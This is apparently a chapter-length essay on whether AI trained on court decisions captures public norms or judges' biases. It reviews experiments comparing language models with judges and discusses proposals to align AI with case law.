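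Real judgments contain reasons as well as results, and the reasons sometimes report what other people think, as Judge Nelson's account of the whalers does. But a judge who mistakes her profession's view for everyone's will sincerely write that any reasonable person would agree with her, and a program that relied on her statement would repeat the mistake.

The calculation also assumed that the decisions are independent, which is optimistic because common-law judges follow one another. If the noise in any two decisions has a correlation of only 0.1, the standard error for 100 decisions is 0.066, about what nine independent decisions would give. It never falls below 0.063, however many cases the program reads.

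### Condorcet's theorem and Vermeule's doubts

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published the jury theorem, the classic argument for trusting large groups. If each member of a group has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority in a group of three will be right about 65% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98% of the time. The theorem seems to support precedent, since one clever critic is unlikely to know better than hundreds of judges who have accepted a rule.

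The theorem also implies that when each judge is more likely to be wrong than right, adding judges makes the majority less reliable. If each judge has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of 101 will be right about 2% of the time.

Shared errors can do similar damage even when judges are right more often than not. If each judge has a 70% chance of being right on seven questions out of ten, but only a 40% chance on the other three because their common training misleads them, each is right 61% of the time on average. The majority of a large court of such judges will be right on nearly all of the seven questions and wrong on nearly all of the other three, so the court will be right about 70% of the time, and adding more judges will not help. If Condorcet's assumptions held, a large court of judges who were each right 61% of the time would almost never be wrong.

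Adrian Vermeule, an American law professor, criticised such reasoning in law in *Many-Minds Arguments in Legal Theory* (2009). He complained that writers often don't make clear whose minds they mean. A larger group may also contain worse minds, because people make less effort when they can rely on others to think. In a court, what many people know may have to pass through one judge or a small panel. The choice in law is also seldom between many minds and one. A legislature has many members too, so the theorem alone does not favour precedent over statutes.

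His point about effort applies to precedent. A judge who follows a rule because forty earlier judges followed it has not given a forty-first opinion on whether it is a good rule. Most of the forty may themselves have relied on the first three. Defenders of precedent can answer that judges hear opposing lawyers attack the rule each time, and that judges will find grounds to distinguish their cases from a bad one. That is a fair reply about individual slips, but not about errors that the opposing lawyers share with the judge.

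Vermeule's question about whose minds also points to a gap between Condorcet's theorem and how people might use it here. Condorcet's voters all answer the question we want answered. Judges usually answer a question about what the law requires, so even independent and highly competent judges could converge on the right answer without telling us what the public thinks.

### Evidence from outside the courts

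A survey can separate the norm from the bias. Suppose researchers describe the careless gatherer to 400 randomly chosen people, whose answers average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.25, giving the average a standard error of 0.0125. Subtracting the survey average from the judges' 0.55 gives an estimated bias of 0.15, with a standard error of about 0.024, so the true bias probably lies between 0.10 and 0.20.

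The subtraction carries any error in the survey into the estimate of the judges' bias. If the survey's wording makes people sound 0.05 more lenient than they are, the estimate will be 0.05 too high. Researchers also need a new survey for each kind of question, because they can't infer a bias in contract cases from a bias about carelessness.

Random assignment of cases lets researchers measure only the differences between judges. If one judge averages 0.60 and a colleague averages 0.50 on randomly assigned cases, adding 0.15 to both averages leaves the gap at 0.10, so the comparison can't detect a shift that both judges share.

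Occasionally a later event shows whether a judge was right. New York law required judges to base bail decisions on whether the defendant was likely to flee. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a program to predict this from the information available at the bail hearing. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran 2026) reports that using the program in place of judges could cut jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime. The program could improve on the judges because it learned from what defendants did after their release, not from the judges' decisions. No later event will show in the same way that Marsh deserved the planks in *Marsh v Dunn*.

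### Stereotypes in early models of case law

Before large language models, researchers used word embeddings to look for attitudes in text. A program makes these by giving each word in a large collection of documents a list of numbers, so that words that appear in similar surroundings get similar lists. Matthews, Hudzina and Sepehr (2022), in *Gender and Racial Stereotype Detection in Legal Opinion Word Embeddings*, made embeddings from more than 12 million American judicial opinions, the oldest from 1650.

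In word embeddings built from court decisions, men's names were more closely associated with words about careers, and women's names with words about family. The effect was 1.75 on a scale from −2 to 2, where 0.5 is a medium effect. Names typical of white Americans were closer to pleasant words than names typical of Black Americans were, with an effect of 0.88. In embeddings built from general web pages, the two effects were 1.81 and 1.41, so on these two tests the judges' language was no more stereotyped than the language of the web pages.

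Other tests used words that matter in court. Male words were closer to "granted" and similar terms, and female words were closer to "denied", with a score of 0.46. When Matthews and his co-authors used only opinions from 2000 onwards, Black and Hispanic surnames still had more negative associations than European ones.

These associations do not prove that judges were prejudiced. If courts deny most prisoners' petitions, and many of the prisoners have Hispanic surnames, those surnames will be near "denied" even if every judge treats every petition alike. The embeddings mix judges' attitudes, police behaviour and who ends up in court. Still, a program that used them to predict a motion's chances could count a party's surname against her.

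Malic, Kumari and Liu (2023) further trained GPT-2, a small language model, on American case law, using separate collections for different periods and for courts in states with different politics. They then had it fill in a blank with a race. The model had learned to connect different races with different legal contexts, whereas a race-blind model would give every race the same probability.

Both studies show that a model learning from judgments can pick up patterns that no judge would state as a rule. Neither study tested how a model would decide a case.

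### The war crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn ran an experiment that later researchers could repeat on machines. The experiment gave US federal judges an appeal based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In the case, a senior officer had supported an army that attacked civilians. He argued that he could not be guilty of aiding its crimes unless he had specifically directed his help towards them.

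Some of the judges received an earlier tribunal decision that supported this argument, and others received one that rejected it. Depending on the version of the case, the officer was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation or a Serb who publicly mocked the tribunal. Neither man's later behaviour was supposed to affect the legal question.

The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but the rates at which they upheld the two men's convictions differed by 45%. Law professors had expected the precedent to matter more than who the defendant was. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and other legal points but never mentioned the officer's character.

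The experiment had only 31 judges, divided among four versions of the case. They could consider the precedent but did not have to follow it, and a judge might argue that remorse is some evidence of what the officer had intended. The experiment therefore doesn't show that judges ignore binding precedent. The mismatch between what influenced the judges' decisions and what they wrote is harder to explain.

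In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) repeated the test with 91 students from elite American law schools and got the opposite result. The students' decisions depended on the precedent, not on sympathy for the defendant.

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran then gave the case to GPT-4o, a large language model that OpenAI trained first to predict what comes next in a text and then to answer questions and follow instructions. They ran each of the four versions 25 times. The precedent significantly affected the results, but the defendant's character did not. GPT-4o differed most from the judges when the precedent supported the conviction and the defendant was the sympathetic officer. It upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, whereas most of the judges reversed it.

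GPT-4o's written reasons cited precedent in 99% of runs, compared with 61% for the judges, and never discussed policy. Posner and Saran tried to make it decide more like a judge. They told it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account, but its answers still did not favour the sympathetic officer. When they told it to reason as a legal realist, it upheld his conviction every time and added policy arguments for doing so. When they asked it to predict how 25 federal judges would vote, it predicted that 17 or 18 would uphold the conviction in all four versions.

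They also repeated the original experiment fourteen times, with other settings and other models. In twelve of these repetitions the results were closer to the students' than to the judges', though not always close. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, differed from the students by about 33 percentage points on average and from the judges by about 60.

Sympathy affected the results in four of the eight repetitions in which the model received the full documents, once in the wrong direction. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the relevant details because it read the longest documents only in summary. But they describe those details as part of the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

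### The official story

Posner and Saran favour the explanation that language models learn what they call the official story. Judgments, textbooks and civics lessons mostly describe judges as applying rules, so a model trained on those texts produces the decisions that such a judge would reach. In an April 2026 lecture, summarised in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said that the way judges actually make decisions differs from the way those decisions are justified in public, and he called this gap a paradox for anyone who wants a machine to imitate judges.

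If that is right, it complicates the sum of norm, bias and noise, because a judgment contains both a result and reasons, and the bias may be in only one of them. In the war crimes experiment, a model trained on the judges' reasons would learn that precedent matters but nothing about sympathy, while a model trained to predict results from facts could pick up the judges' sympathy even if the word never appeared. Posner and Saran think that further training on published opinions would be unlikely to teach a model to consider sympathy, but they allow that it might learn a statistical link between the type of case and the outcome. That link would be hard to find in real law reports, because judges also write the statement of facts, and a judge who has decided against someone has little reason to mention that person's good works.

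One rival explanation is that companies train their models to behave responsibly, which may include obeying the law. Another is that GPT-4o may have been the better judge, since it used the precedent and ignored something irrelevant. Posner and Saran reject this second explanation because it implies that the students were better judges than the professionals, but their objection is weak. Students could be better than judges at ignoring a defendant's character and much worse at running a trial or noticing that a rule will have absurd results.

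### Kansas or Nebraska?

American judges rarely hear war crimes appeals, so such a case is an odd way to test them. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) instead gave 61 federal judges a car accident case. A passenger was badly hurt and sued her friend, the driver. The court had valued her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. She would get the full amount if Nebraska law applied, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000.

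The accident happened in one of these states, while both friends lived in the other. Some judges imagined sitting in Wyoming, whose simple rule is to apply the law of the place of the accident. Others imagined sitting in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The researchers took this to mean the state where both friends lived. They also varied which friend was more sympathetic.

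The judges had 50 minutes. Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected their decisions, and no evidence that sympathy did. The effect of sympathy in the war crimes case may therefore be limited to that kind of case, or partly due to the small sample.

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same documents 200 times to GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, and then tried seven other models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. They counted how often each model reached the result that the experiment's designers considered correct.

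| Who decided | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---:|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-4.1 made systematic errors that left its score no better than chance. Under both legal tests, it chose the state where the friends lived, so it was right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming.

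The judges' errors had a pattern too. If they had all followed the law, about 28 of the 61 would have applied the Kansas cap, but only about 19 did. Posner and Saran think many judges found it unjust to deny a disfigured woman most of her damages, and they point out that fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind. The judges followed the law more closely under Wyoming's rule than under South Dakota's vaguer test, which gave them more room to avoid the cap.

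This looks like a view that judges share. It departs from the law as the experimenters defined it, but we cannot tell whether it also departs from public opinion, because the experiment did not ask the public. An elected legislature passed the Kansas cap, but ordinary people who read about the passenger's injuries might dislike the cap as much as the judges did. In that case, the judges would be closer to the public than GPT-5 was.

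The score of 52% is also unfair to the judges. Posner and Saran themselves doubt that South Dakota's test has only one right answer, since it requires a court to weigh several connections, including where the injury happened. One judge gave respectable legal reasons for choosing Kansas, where the friends had rented the car, the accident happened and the passenger was treated. If the test allows both answers, GPT-5 had discretion in South Dakota and exercised it the same way all 100 times.

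Both models with perfect scores came out in 2025, and the results may not hold for their successors. But the trend was fairly clear, with the newest models in the comparison following the formal rule most closely.

### Law against justice

In both of these experiments, the model had instructions to act as a judge. Katz and Zamir (2026) changed the instructions in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*. They ran six experiments, with a total of about 50,000 decisions, on cases in which a legal rule conflicted with fairness in the particular circumstances. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with members of the public and with legal professionals, including judges.

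People tended to balance the rules and fairness, but the models did not. When Katz and Zamir told the models to follow the law, fairness made little difference to their answers, and when the models were told to do justice, the rules made little difference. Supplying precedents or asking for reasons had little effect. Some prompts, such as asking the models to predict what judges would decide, made them somewhat less rigid, but they were still much more rigid than people.

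In *AI and the Law*, Katz describes a related experiment on contracts. People sometimes gave up their legal rights or shared the loss when the other side faced genuine hardship, but GPT-4o almost never shared a loss.

The results are a problem for anyone who wants to infer a society's norm from a model. The same system gave a strict or a lenient answer depending on a line in its instructions. Either answer might match what some people think, but we cannot learn from the model's output how most people would combine the two.

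Katz and Zamir also found much less variation in the models' answers than in people's. Consistency is usually a virtue in a court, since litigants would rather not have the outcome depend on which judge they get. But consistent answers can still be biased, as GPT-4.1's performance in Wyoming illustrates. Running one model 100 times is also quite different from consulting 100 judges, because Condorcet's theorem requires independent errors and repeated runs share any errors that come from the model's training.

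The models were less consistent on harder questions. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested models on 500 questions based on published American cases in which the panel's judges had disagreed. Each question asked which side should win, with names and other identifying facts changed so that a model would be less likely to recall the case. Posner and Saran report that some models gave conflicting answers to the same question in up to half of the tests, even on the setting meant to remove randomness.

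Those models are older than GPT-5, so the rate may well have fallen. But the contrast fits Hart's distinction between the settled core of a rule and its doubtful margin. It is obvious how Wyoming's rule about accidents applies to a crash in Kansas. Where experienced judges split, a model trained on what judges write may have no clear pattern to continue. In his lecture, Posner said of a case that could go either way, "I want a human to flip the coin so ...".

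### Case law is only part of the training

These experiments don't isolate what a machine learns from precedent. GPT-5 and its rivals learned from enormous collections of text that include court decisions, news, fiction, textbooks and arguments on the internet. Their makers then trained them further, using methods and examples that they mostly keep private. If GPT-5 applies a rule strictly, it may have learned to do so from judgments, from descriptions of judges or from the later training.

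Rizner and Krzus's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* suggests that the other ingredients matter a great deal. They collected 158,388 decisions from five leading AI systems on whether someone should break a contract and pay damages when that would be more profitable. Holmes treated a contract as roughly that kind of choice, while other theorists see it as a promise that people ought to keep. On identical facts, the systems' rates of recommending breach differed by as much as 96 percentage points. All the companies can obtain the same American contract cases, so differences in access to precedent are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

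A study of public opinion gets a little closer to measuring the effect of training text. In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025) asked eight models the questions about 32 Supreme Court cases that Jessee, Malhotra and Sen had put to the American public, 30 times for each case. They also searched five large collections of training text for documents about each issue, and had another model rate how much each document supported the Court's decision.

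The researchers knew exactly which collection of text two versions of a model called OLMo were trained on. Those models' answers had correlations of 0.63 and 0.57 with the opinions in that collection. Most of the eight models had no significant correlation with the public's answers. The exceptions included one version of Llama 3, which matched Democratic voters about as well as it matched its likely training text, and an older model, T0, which was significantly correlated only with the public.

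Thirty-two cases is a small sample, most of the models were small, and the ratings of documents came from a model that agreed only fairly well with human readers. The collections also did not consist of case law. But Xu and his colleagues could detect the gap between the models and the public because they had a survey. If they had compared the models only with the text, the models would have seemed to learn well from it.

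Judges have also begun to ask language models what ordinary words mean. Posner's lecture described a federal appeal judge who asked one whether installing a trampoline at ground level counts as "landscaping". In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers to such questions with people's. The correlation was moderate at best, even though a model has read far more ordinary English than any judge and so ought to be well suited to this use. They thought the correlation too weak for legal decisions.

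A cleaner experiment on precedent would train two otherwise identical models, one with court decisions and one without, and compare both with a survey of the public. Malic and colleagues did part of this when they trained GPT-2 on different sets of cases, but GPT-2 is tiny by present standards, and they were studying racial associations. Posner and Saran knew of no evidence about how models decide cases when a company has specially trained them to act as judges.

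### Models of judges

Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* that many popular datasets for legal AI consist of judgments, which judges write. A system that learns to produce the outcome from the text is therefore a model of a judge, even if its makers describe it as a model of the law. The lawyers' side of the argument is mostly missing, because a judgment records the claims the judge thought worth answering, in the judge's words, and leaves out the arguments that persuaded a client to settle.

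They also argue that a common-law judge makes rules as well as applying them, and has to reinterpret old precedents as society changes. A system trained on past judgments is badly placed to do this because it learns from what judges have already decided. They conclude that developers should concentrate on tools for lawyers. A lawyer's argument succeeds if it persuades a judge, which researchers can measure, but people may disagree for decades about whether a judge developed the law well.

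The argument belongs to one side of the dispute over whether judges find or make law, but its conclusion depends on that dispute less than one might expect. Even if Sachs is right that judges could find law in the shared practice of lawyers, that practice changes, so a judge has to find what lawyers accept today. A model trained on old reports could miss such a change, just as it could miss a change in public morals. The declaratory theory would answer this objection to an automated judge only if the custom never changed, and neither Hale nor Blackstone believed that.

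Some of their objections are now out of date. They wrote that legal AI struggled to give reasons for its decisions, whereas Posner and Saran found GPT-5's opinions clear and accurate in every run. The reasons a model gives may not be what produced its answer, but the war crimes experiment raised the same doubt about judges.

Valvoda and colleagues worry about concentrated power no matter how good the models are, and they want legal systems to keep a diverse set of decision-makers. They point out that judges work separately and can check one another. A biased judge affects the cases in her own court until a colleague disagrees or a higher court reverses her. A widely used system would apply a mistaken rule everywhere at once and create new precedents faster than people could test them.

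The sum of norm, bias and noise gives another reason to agree with them. When many judges decide cases about careless gatherers, researchers can detect the part of each judge's error that is her own by comparing her rulings with her colleagues'. If one model decided all the cases, all of its error would be shared, and researchers would have no other rulings to compare with the model's.

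## What proposals to align AI with case law assume about courts

An AI system can learn from judges without taking their place. Suppose someone tells an AI assistant to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, for the day of the Indianapolis 500 motor race, when a room costs $1,000. Boeglin (2026) uses this example in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* to argue that the law already contains the lessons the assistant needs. The assistant could learn from centuries of disputes between employers and their agents when to check before spending money and whose interests to serve. It could learn from criminal law not to blackmail the hotelier into a discount.

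An assistant like this does not decide lawsuits, so most of the worries Valvoda and colleagues raised about automated judges do not apply to it. But if it takes its standards from court decisions, its behaviour will depend on what those decisions contain.

### What the proposals take a precedent to be

Nay's *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information* argues that AI systems should learn what a society values mainly from its law. The paper grants that law reflects who has held political power, but still calls it "the most democratic encapsulation of the norms and values of the governed". It compares law to both an engine and a camera, because law shapes how people behave and also shows what they value.

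Nay treats judicial decisions mainly as data that show how standards such as "reasonable" apply to particular facts. A system could learn those standards from past cases before it acts. He accepts that the data may contain political bias, even where judges are supposed to be independent. He also thinks researchers need to work out how much weight to give different parts of the law, since some areas change too slowly to express what people now think. Precedents are therefore evidence of varying quality for him. If courts enforce a rule for long enough, people may come to expect it. Agreement between the rule and public opinion is then partly the courts' doing, which can make the law a less reliable record of what people think independently.

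*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) bases its case mainly on the legitimacy of the process that produces law. On this argument, a precedent deserves respect because of the process that produced it. The paper contrasts this process with the way AI companies write rules for their own models. Anthropic's original constitution for its Claude models, for instance, drew on both the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The paper regards the law as a minimum that a safe system should meet, but one that does not cover everything that matters.

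The proposals deliberately take no side between Hart, Dworkin and other legal theorists. That is sensible in a survey meant to attract wide support, and it makes little difference when the law is a statute against fraud. Neutrality is harder with case law. When an old precedent looks wrong, a developer has to decide whether it is a mistaken report of the law or a rule that stays in force until a court or legislature changes it, and the theories disagree about which it is.

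Boeglin locates a society's ethics mainly in its statutes, regulations and constitutions. Case law shows how these apply in practice, and because courts follow precedent, the guidance will usually hold when similar facts recur. This is a good description of courts interpreting statutes, but it fits the common law of contract or negligence less well, because there the decisions supply the rule and also apply it.

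Elsewhere Boeglin borrows Holmes's idea that law is a prediction of what courts will do. He argues that a system can't learn ethics just by watching people, who often behave badly, but may be able to learn what is lawful by watching judges. He cites the rate at which American federal appeal courts affirm trial courts' decisions, more than 90%, to show that lawyers agree about legality more than people agree about ethics. But that figure measures agreement among judges, so a bias they all shared would raise it. It is also high partly because appeal courts defer to trial judges on many points.

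His examples of how courts decide what is reasonable include Hand's ruling against the tugs, in which Hand judged common practice instead of reporting it. The same problem arises with another of his examples, a 1974 case in which Washington state's highest court held that it was unreasonable not to give a patient a pressure test for glaucoma, although local eye doctors did not normally give one.

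In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2025) compares precedent to the text on which companies train language models. A judge looks for a pattern in past decisions and extends it to a new case, and a model does something similar with its training text. When several patterns fit, both need something besides past examples to settle which one to extend. Hart thought the judge then has to choose, while Dworkin wanted her to find the reading that best fits and justifies the law as a whole. The American law professor Cass Sunstein wants her to reason by analogy from settled decisions, which he calls fixed points, because people can often agree on a result without agreeing on the reasons for it.

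Caputo matches these theories to two training methods. Dworkin's use of principles resembles Constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed. In this method, a model judges its own or another model's answers against written principles, and developers use that feedback in training. Sunstein's theory is closer to case-based reasoning, in which developers give a model decided examples and have it extend the pattern. Caputo suggests that the examples would make the model's behaviour more predictable, because the developers know what "fair" meant in the cases they chose.

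But the comparison between precedent and training text fails on authority, because ordinary training text binds nobody. Caputo himself quotes the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah, who wrote that the whole idea of a system of precedent is that judges must sometimes follow decisions they disagree with. Unless developers prevent it, a thousand blog posts repeating a mistake about the law may influence a model more than the one judgment that corrects it.

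*Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024), a similar short paper, describes law as general rules from a democratic authority, to which courts give specific content case by case. That fits Hart's ban on vehicles in the park, which a town council might have passed, but not *Marsh v Dunn*, where no council had made a rule about driftwood for the judges to apply.

### Does the case for statutes extend to precedents?

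Nay's argument that law records public values depends on elections. Legislators who misread public opinion may lose their seats, so he considers a statute better evidence of what citizens think than a poll, which usually covers only mainstream issues and whose results depend on how questions are worded. An appointed judge who misreads public opinion about negligence keeps her job, as she should. Many American state judges do face elections, but few voters will know how they have decided cases on the economic loss rule. Boeglin recognises this difference between statutes and case law, claiming democratic legitimacy chiefly for statutes and only "to a certain extent" for the common law.

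A defender of case law can reply that legislatures may override the courts, which is true of most common-law rules but not of constitutional rulings in the United States. This power gives elected politicians the last word, but it doesn't show that they approve of the rules they leave alone. For example, English law once had a rule against returning money that someone paid because of a mistake about the law. In 1994 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended abolishing the rule. Parliament had not done so by 1998, when the House of Lords abolished it in *Kleinwort Benson*. Parliament then left the new rule alone too, except that in 2004 it cut back the time limit for reclaiming tax. It had tolerated two opposite rules within a few years, so its inaction is poor evidence that legislators or voters preferred either. The 2004 change shows that the power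 to override is real, but it also suggests that Parliament is more likely to use it when a lot of public money is at stake.

Another reply is that judges give public reasons. Kolt and colleagues argue that reasons make it easier to oversee people who hold power, and that giving reasons respects the people a decision affects. Courts do better here than AI companies, which often keep important parts of their training methods private. Anyone can read a judgment and explain why it is wrong, although judges write mainly for other lawyers.

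Courts also hear the parties to a case, as Steilen emphasised, but not the many others who will live under the ruling. Kolt and colleagues mention several ways the public can take part in the wider legal system, such as writing to legislators, commenting on proposed regulations and serving on juries. Of these, only jury service takes place in court, and jurors do not write precedents.

These replies give good reasons to obey precedents and to prefer them to a rulebook that a company wrote in private, but they don't show that precedents record what the public thinks. If two football captains agree to toss a coin, the result legitimately settles who kicks off, but it doesn't show which team the crowd wanted to start.

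*Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* proposes a way to get closer to the public's views. When someone endorses a principle such as fairness, a language model would generate examples of how it might apply, and the person would pick out those that match what they meant. Researchers could also look for people who chose different principles but agreed about the examples. This uses the method of precedent, with members of the public in place of judges. The paper reports no trial of the idea and warns that a model may produce mostly obvious examples. If so, people would give few answers about doubtful cases, where guidance matters most.

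### Evidence or authority

The proposals leave developers with two ways to use precedents. One is to treat them as evidence of a norm that exists apart from them, as Hale and Blackstone did. Surveys, academic criticism or decisions from other countries could then correct a precedent that misstated the norm. Nay wants to weight legal data by how well it expresses people's views, which suggests this design.

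The other is to treat precedents as authoritative rules. The system follows a precedent because a court with the power to bind others laid it down, whether or not it reflects what anyone else thinks. Kolt and colleagues' argument from legitimacy lends support to this approach, although they do not commit to it. Under this approach, only a higher court, a later decision of the same court or a statute can correct a precedent.

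The designs usually produce the same answers, because most precedents state rules that nobody disputes. The rule about mistakes of law is a useful test because the designs produce opposite answers when applied to it.

### A question for a model trained up to 1997

Suppose Orr rents a workshop in Leeds. In 1996 the roof leaks, and she pays her landlord £800 towards the repair because they both wrongly believe that the law makes tenants contribute when the lease doesn't mention repairs. In December 1997 Orr discovers the mistake and asks an AI assistant whether the landlord must return the money. The assistant has learned from English court decisions up to that month.

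The leading case was *Bilbie v Lumley* (1802). An insurer had paid a claim after seeing a letter that would have entitled him to refuse. He had not realised the letter's legal significance, but the court would not let him recover the money, reasoning that everyone must be taken to know the law. In *Kelly v Solari* (1841), by contrast, an insurance company had paid a widow on a life policy that had lapsed because of an unpaid premium. Its directors said they had forgotten the lapse. The court held that a company could recover money paid under such a mistake of fact, even if it had been careless. Orr had made no mistake about the roof, the lease or the bill, only about the law.

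If the assistant treats precedents as authority, it will answer no. In 1997 that was correct advice about what would happen in court, because any trial judge in England, and the Court of Appeal, would have had to refuse her claim. The assistant would also be right to give the landlord the same answer, and not to change it because Orr seemed more sympathetic. It would not count the many later cases that applied *Bilbie* as separate opinions that the rule was good, since most of those judges had to follow it.

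But less than a year later, the House of Lords abolished the rule. Its decision applied to earlier payments, so by the Lords' account the landlord had owed Orr the money all along. On that account, the assistant had misstated the law, even though it had correctly reported what every lower court would do. An assistant that still relied on its 1997 materials would keep giving the wrong answer. Kolt and colleagues see an advantage of legal alignment in the fact that courts and legislatures keep the law up to date, but they add that developers also have to update the legal materials their systems use.

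A different failure would occur if the landlord asked his own assistant what he *should* do. The 1802 rule let him keep the £800 but did not require him to, and the judges who applied it were mostly worried about reopening old transactions. An assistant that had learned its ethics from precedent might infer that English society sees nothing wrong with keeping money that was never due. Treating the law as a lower bound avoids this error, because the assistant would infer from the rule only that the landlord may lawfully keep the money.

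Now suppose the assistant treats precedents as evidence. Its answer then depends on what they are evidence of. If they are evidence of the norms lawyers accept, there was plenty of evidence against the 1802 rule by 1997. Academic writers had criticized it for decades, and the Law Commission wanted it abolished. The highest courts of Canada and Australia had abandoned it in 1989 and 1992. English judges had also made exceptions, for example by treating a mistake about foreign law as one of fact. An assistant that had learned only from English decisions would have some of this evidence, since a few judgments discussed the criticism. It might well infer a broader principle that people should return money they received by mistake, in which case it would answer yes.

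That answer anticipates how the law would change, and it treats mistakes of law and fact alike, which is hard to argue against. But it could have cost Orr her money. If she had relied on it and sued at once, the trial judge would have had to rule against her, and she would probably have paid some of the landlord's legal costs. The bank in *Kleinwort Benson* could afford to go to the House of Lords, but an £800 claim would not justify the expense. Once her time to appeal had run out, the judgment would normally have been final, even after the Lords changed the rule. If she had believed the pessimistic answer and done nothing, she could still have claimed the money in 1999.

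If the norm is what the public thinks, the decisions contain even less of what the assistant needs. Ordinary people might say that the landlord should return the money, or that he should keep it if he has already spent it on the roof, and someone would have to ask them which they think.

The best answer for Orr would have separated the current law from the prospect of change. It would have told her, as a good solicitor would, that a court would refuse her claim for now, but that the rule was under heavy criticism and the House of Lords was free to abolish it. The majority in *Mayelane* treated Tsonga marriage custom the same way, reporting what the witnesses had said and then openly stating what it was changing.

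### Who decides the correction?

A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how much weight the developer gave each source. Suppose a developer scores the English decisions at −1, for keeping the money, and all the other evidence at +1, for returning it. If the decisions get 60% of the weight, the total is −0.2 and the assistant answers no, but if they get 40%, the total is +0.2 and it answers yes. The cases don't determine the weights, so a developer who dislikes the rule can choose 40% and describe the result as a more accurate reading of the law.

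Returning the money also raises the questions of whether the landlord should have a defence if he has already spent it, how long Orr should have to sue, and whether someone who followed what every lawyer then believed made a mistake at all. The House of Lords split three to two on a version of the last question, and Parliament later legislated on the time limit for tax claims. An assistant that "corrected" the 1802 rule would have to answer all of these questions, and whoever trained it would have made policy for everyone who used it. A judge who makes these choices at least signs her name to them, and she can make them only when someone brings her a case.

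Caputo's discussion of Sunstein includes a warning about correcting the law by appeal to a general principle. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), Holmes wrote the US Supreme Court's opinion allowing Virginia to sterilise a woman against her will. Sunstein thinks Holmes was wrong to reason from a very general principle about public welfare without testing it against narrower principles that also explained the earlier cases. An AI system that is allowed to depart from precedent for the sake of fairness could make the same kind of error, and its designers might not notice if they agreed with the principle.

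Two of the proposals include helpful limits. Nay argues that only human institutions should set new precedents. Kolt and colleagues warn that letting AI systems choose which laws to follow could erode the rule of law, but they also insist that a well-aligned system would not help enforce laws that support slavery or genocide. They leave open what it should do in less extreme cases, where laws or judicial decisions reflect or deepen inequality.

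Boeglin has a simpler answer to people who say that the law is too flawed to learn from. He argues that if a rule is bad, we should change it for everyone, and that it is unclear why AI should follow different rules from the rest of us. This is persuasive about conduct, since an assistant that ignored the 1802 rule because its designers disapproved of it would have misled Orr. It is less persuasive about values. People who obey a law can still think it is wrong and campaign to change it, but a system that learned its values from precedent would have no independent reason to think the law was wrong.

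A developer who treats precedents as authority still has to make policy choices, such as which country's courts count, how often to update the materials and what the system should do when precedents conflict. But these choices are easier to check than a set of weights, because a lawyer can compare the system's answers with the decisions it is supposed to follow.

### Asking a language model what words mean

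Courts often give words in a contract or statute their ordinary meaning, which is a fact about how people speak that judges are supposed to find, not invent. Some judges and scholars hope that language models, which learn from far more text than any judge reads, can help with this narrower kind of finding.

The judge who asked about the trampoline was Kevin Newsom, in the insurance case *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024). ChatGPT told him that "landscaping" could include installing one. The answer did not affect the result, because the landscaper had said on his application that he did not install playground equipment. Boeglin reports that in a later case about a robbery, Newsom asked three models whether a man who points a gun at a cashier has "physically restrained" him. The law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman have argued that models can also help interpret contracts.

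This is the declaratory theory at its most plausible, since nobody thinks judges invent the meanings of ordinary English words. But there are several objections to using a model as evidence of those meanings. In *Against AI Jurisprudence* (2025), Dasha Pruss and Jessie Allen argue that the promise of turning judging into an empirical exercise this way is false. A chatbot's answer depends on which texts the company collected and how it trained the model afterwards, as well as on how people use the word, so it doesn't measure usage. A judge can inspect neither the texts nor the training. Even if the answer did measure usage, a judge would still have to explain why a common use of "restrained" should decide how long someone spends in prison.

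Andrew Coan and Harry Surden are less hostile in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*. They accept that models can be useful to judges and lawyers, but show that the answers are highly sensitive to the wording of a prompt and to counterarguments. Someone therefore has to decide what to ask and when to stop arguing, which takes the same kind of judgment the model was supposed to replace. Newsom could have asked whether people call a trampoline landscaping, or whether a homeowner would expect a landscaper to install one, and the answers might differ.

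Pruss and Allen's objection that a model does not measure usage can be partly tested by comparing models' answers with people's. Purushothama and colleagues found only a moderate match, though newer models may do better. If they do, a judge could reasonably use one to check her own sense of a word, as she might use a dictionary. Coan and Surden's objection would remain even if the match were perfect, because a judge would still have to choose which question to ask.

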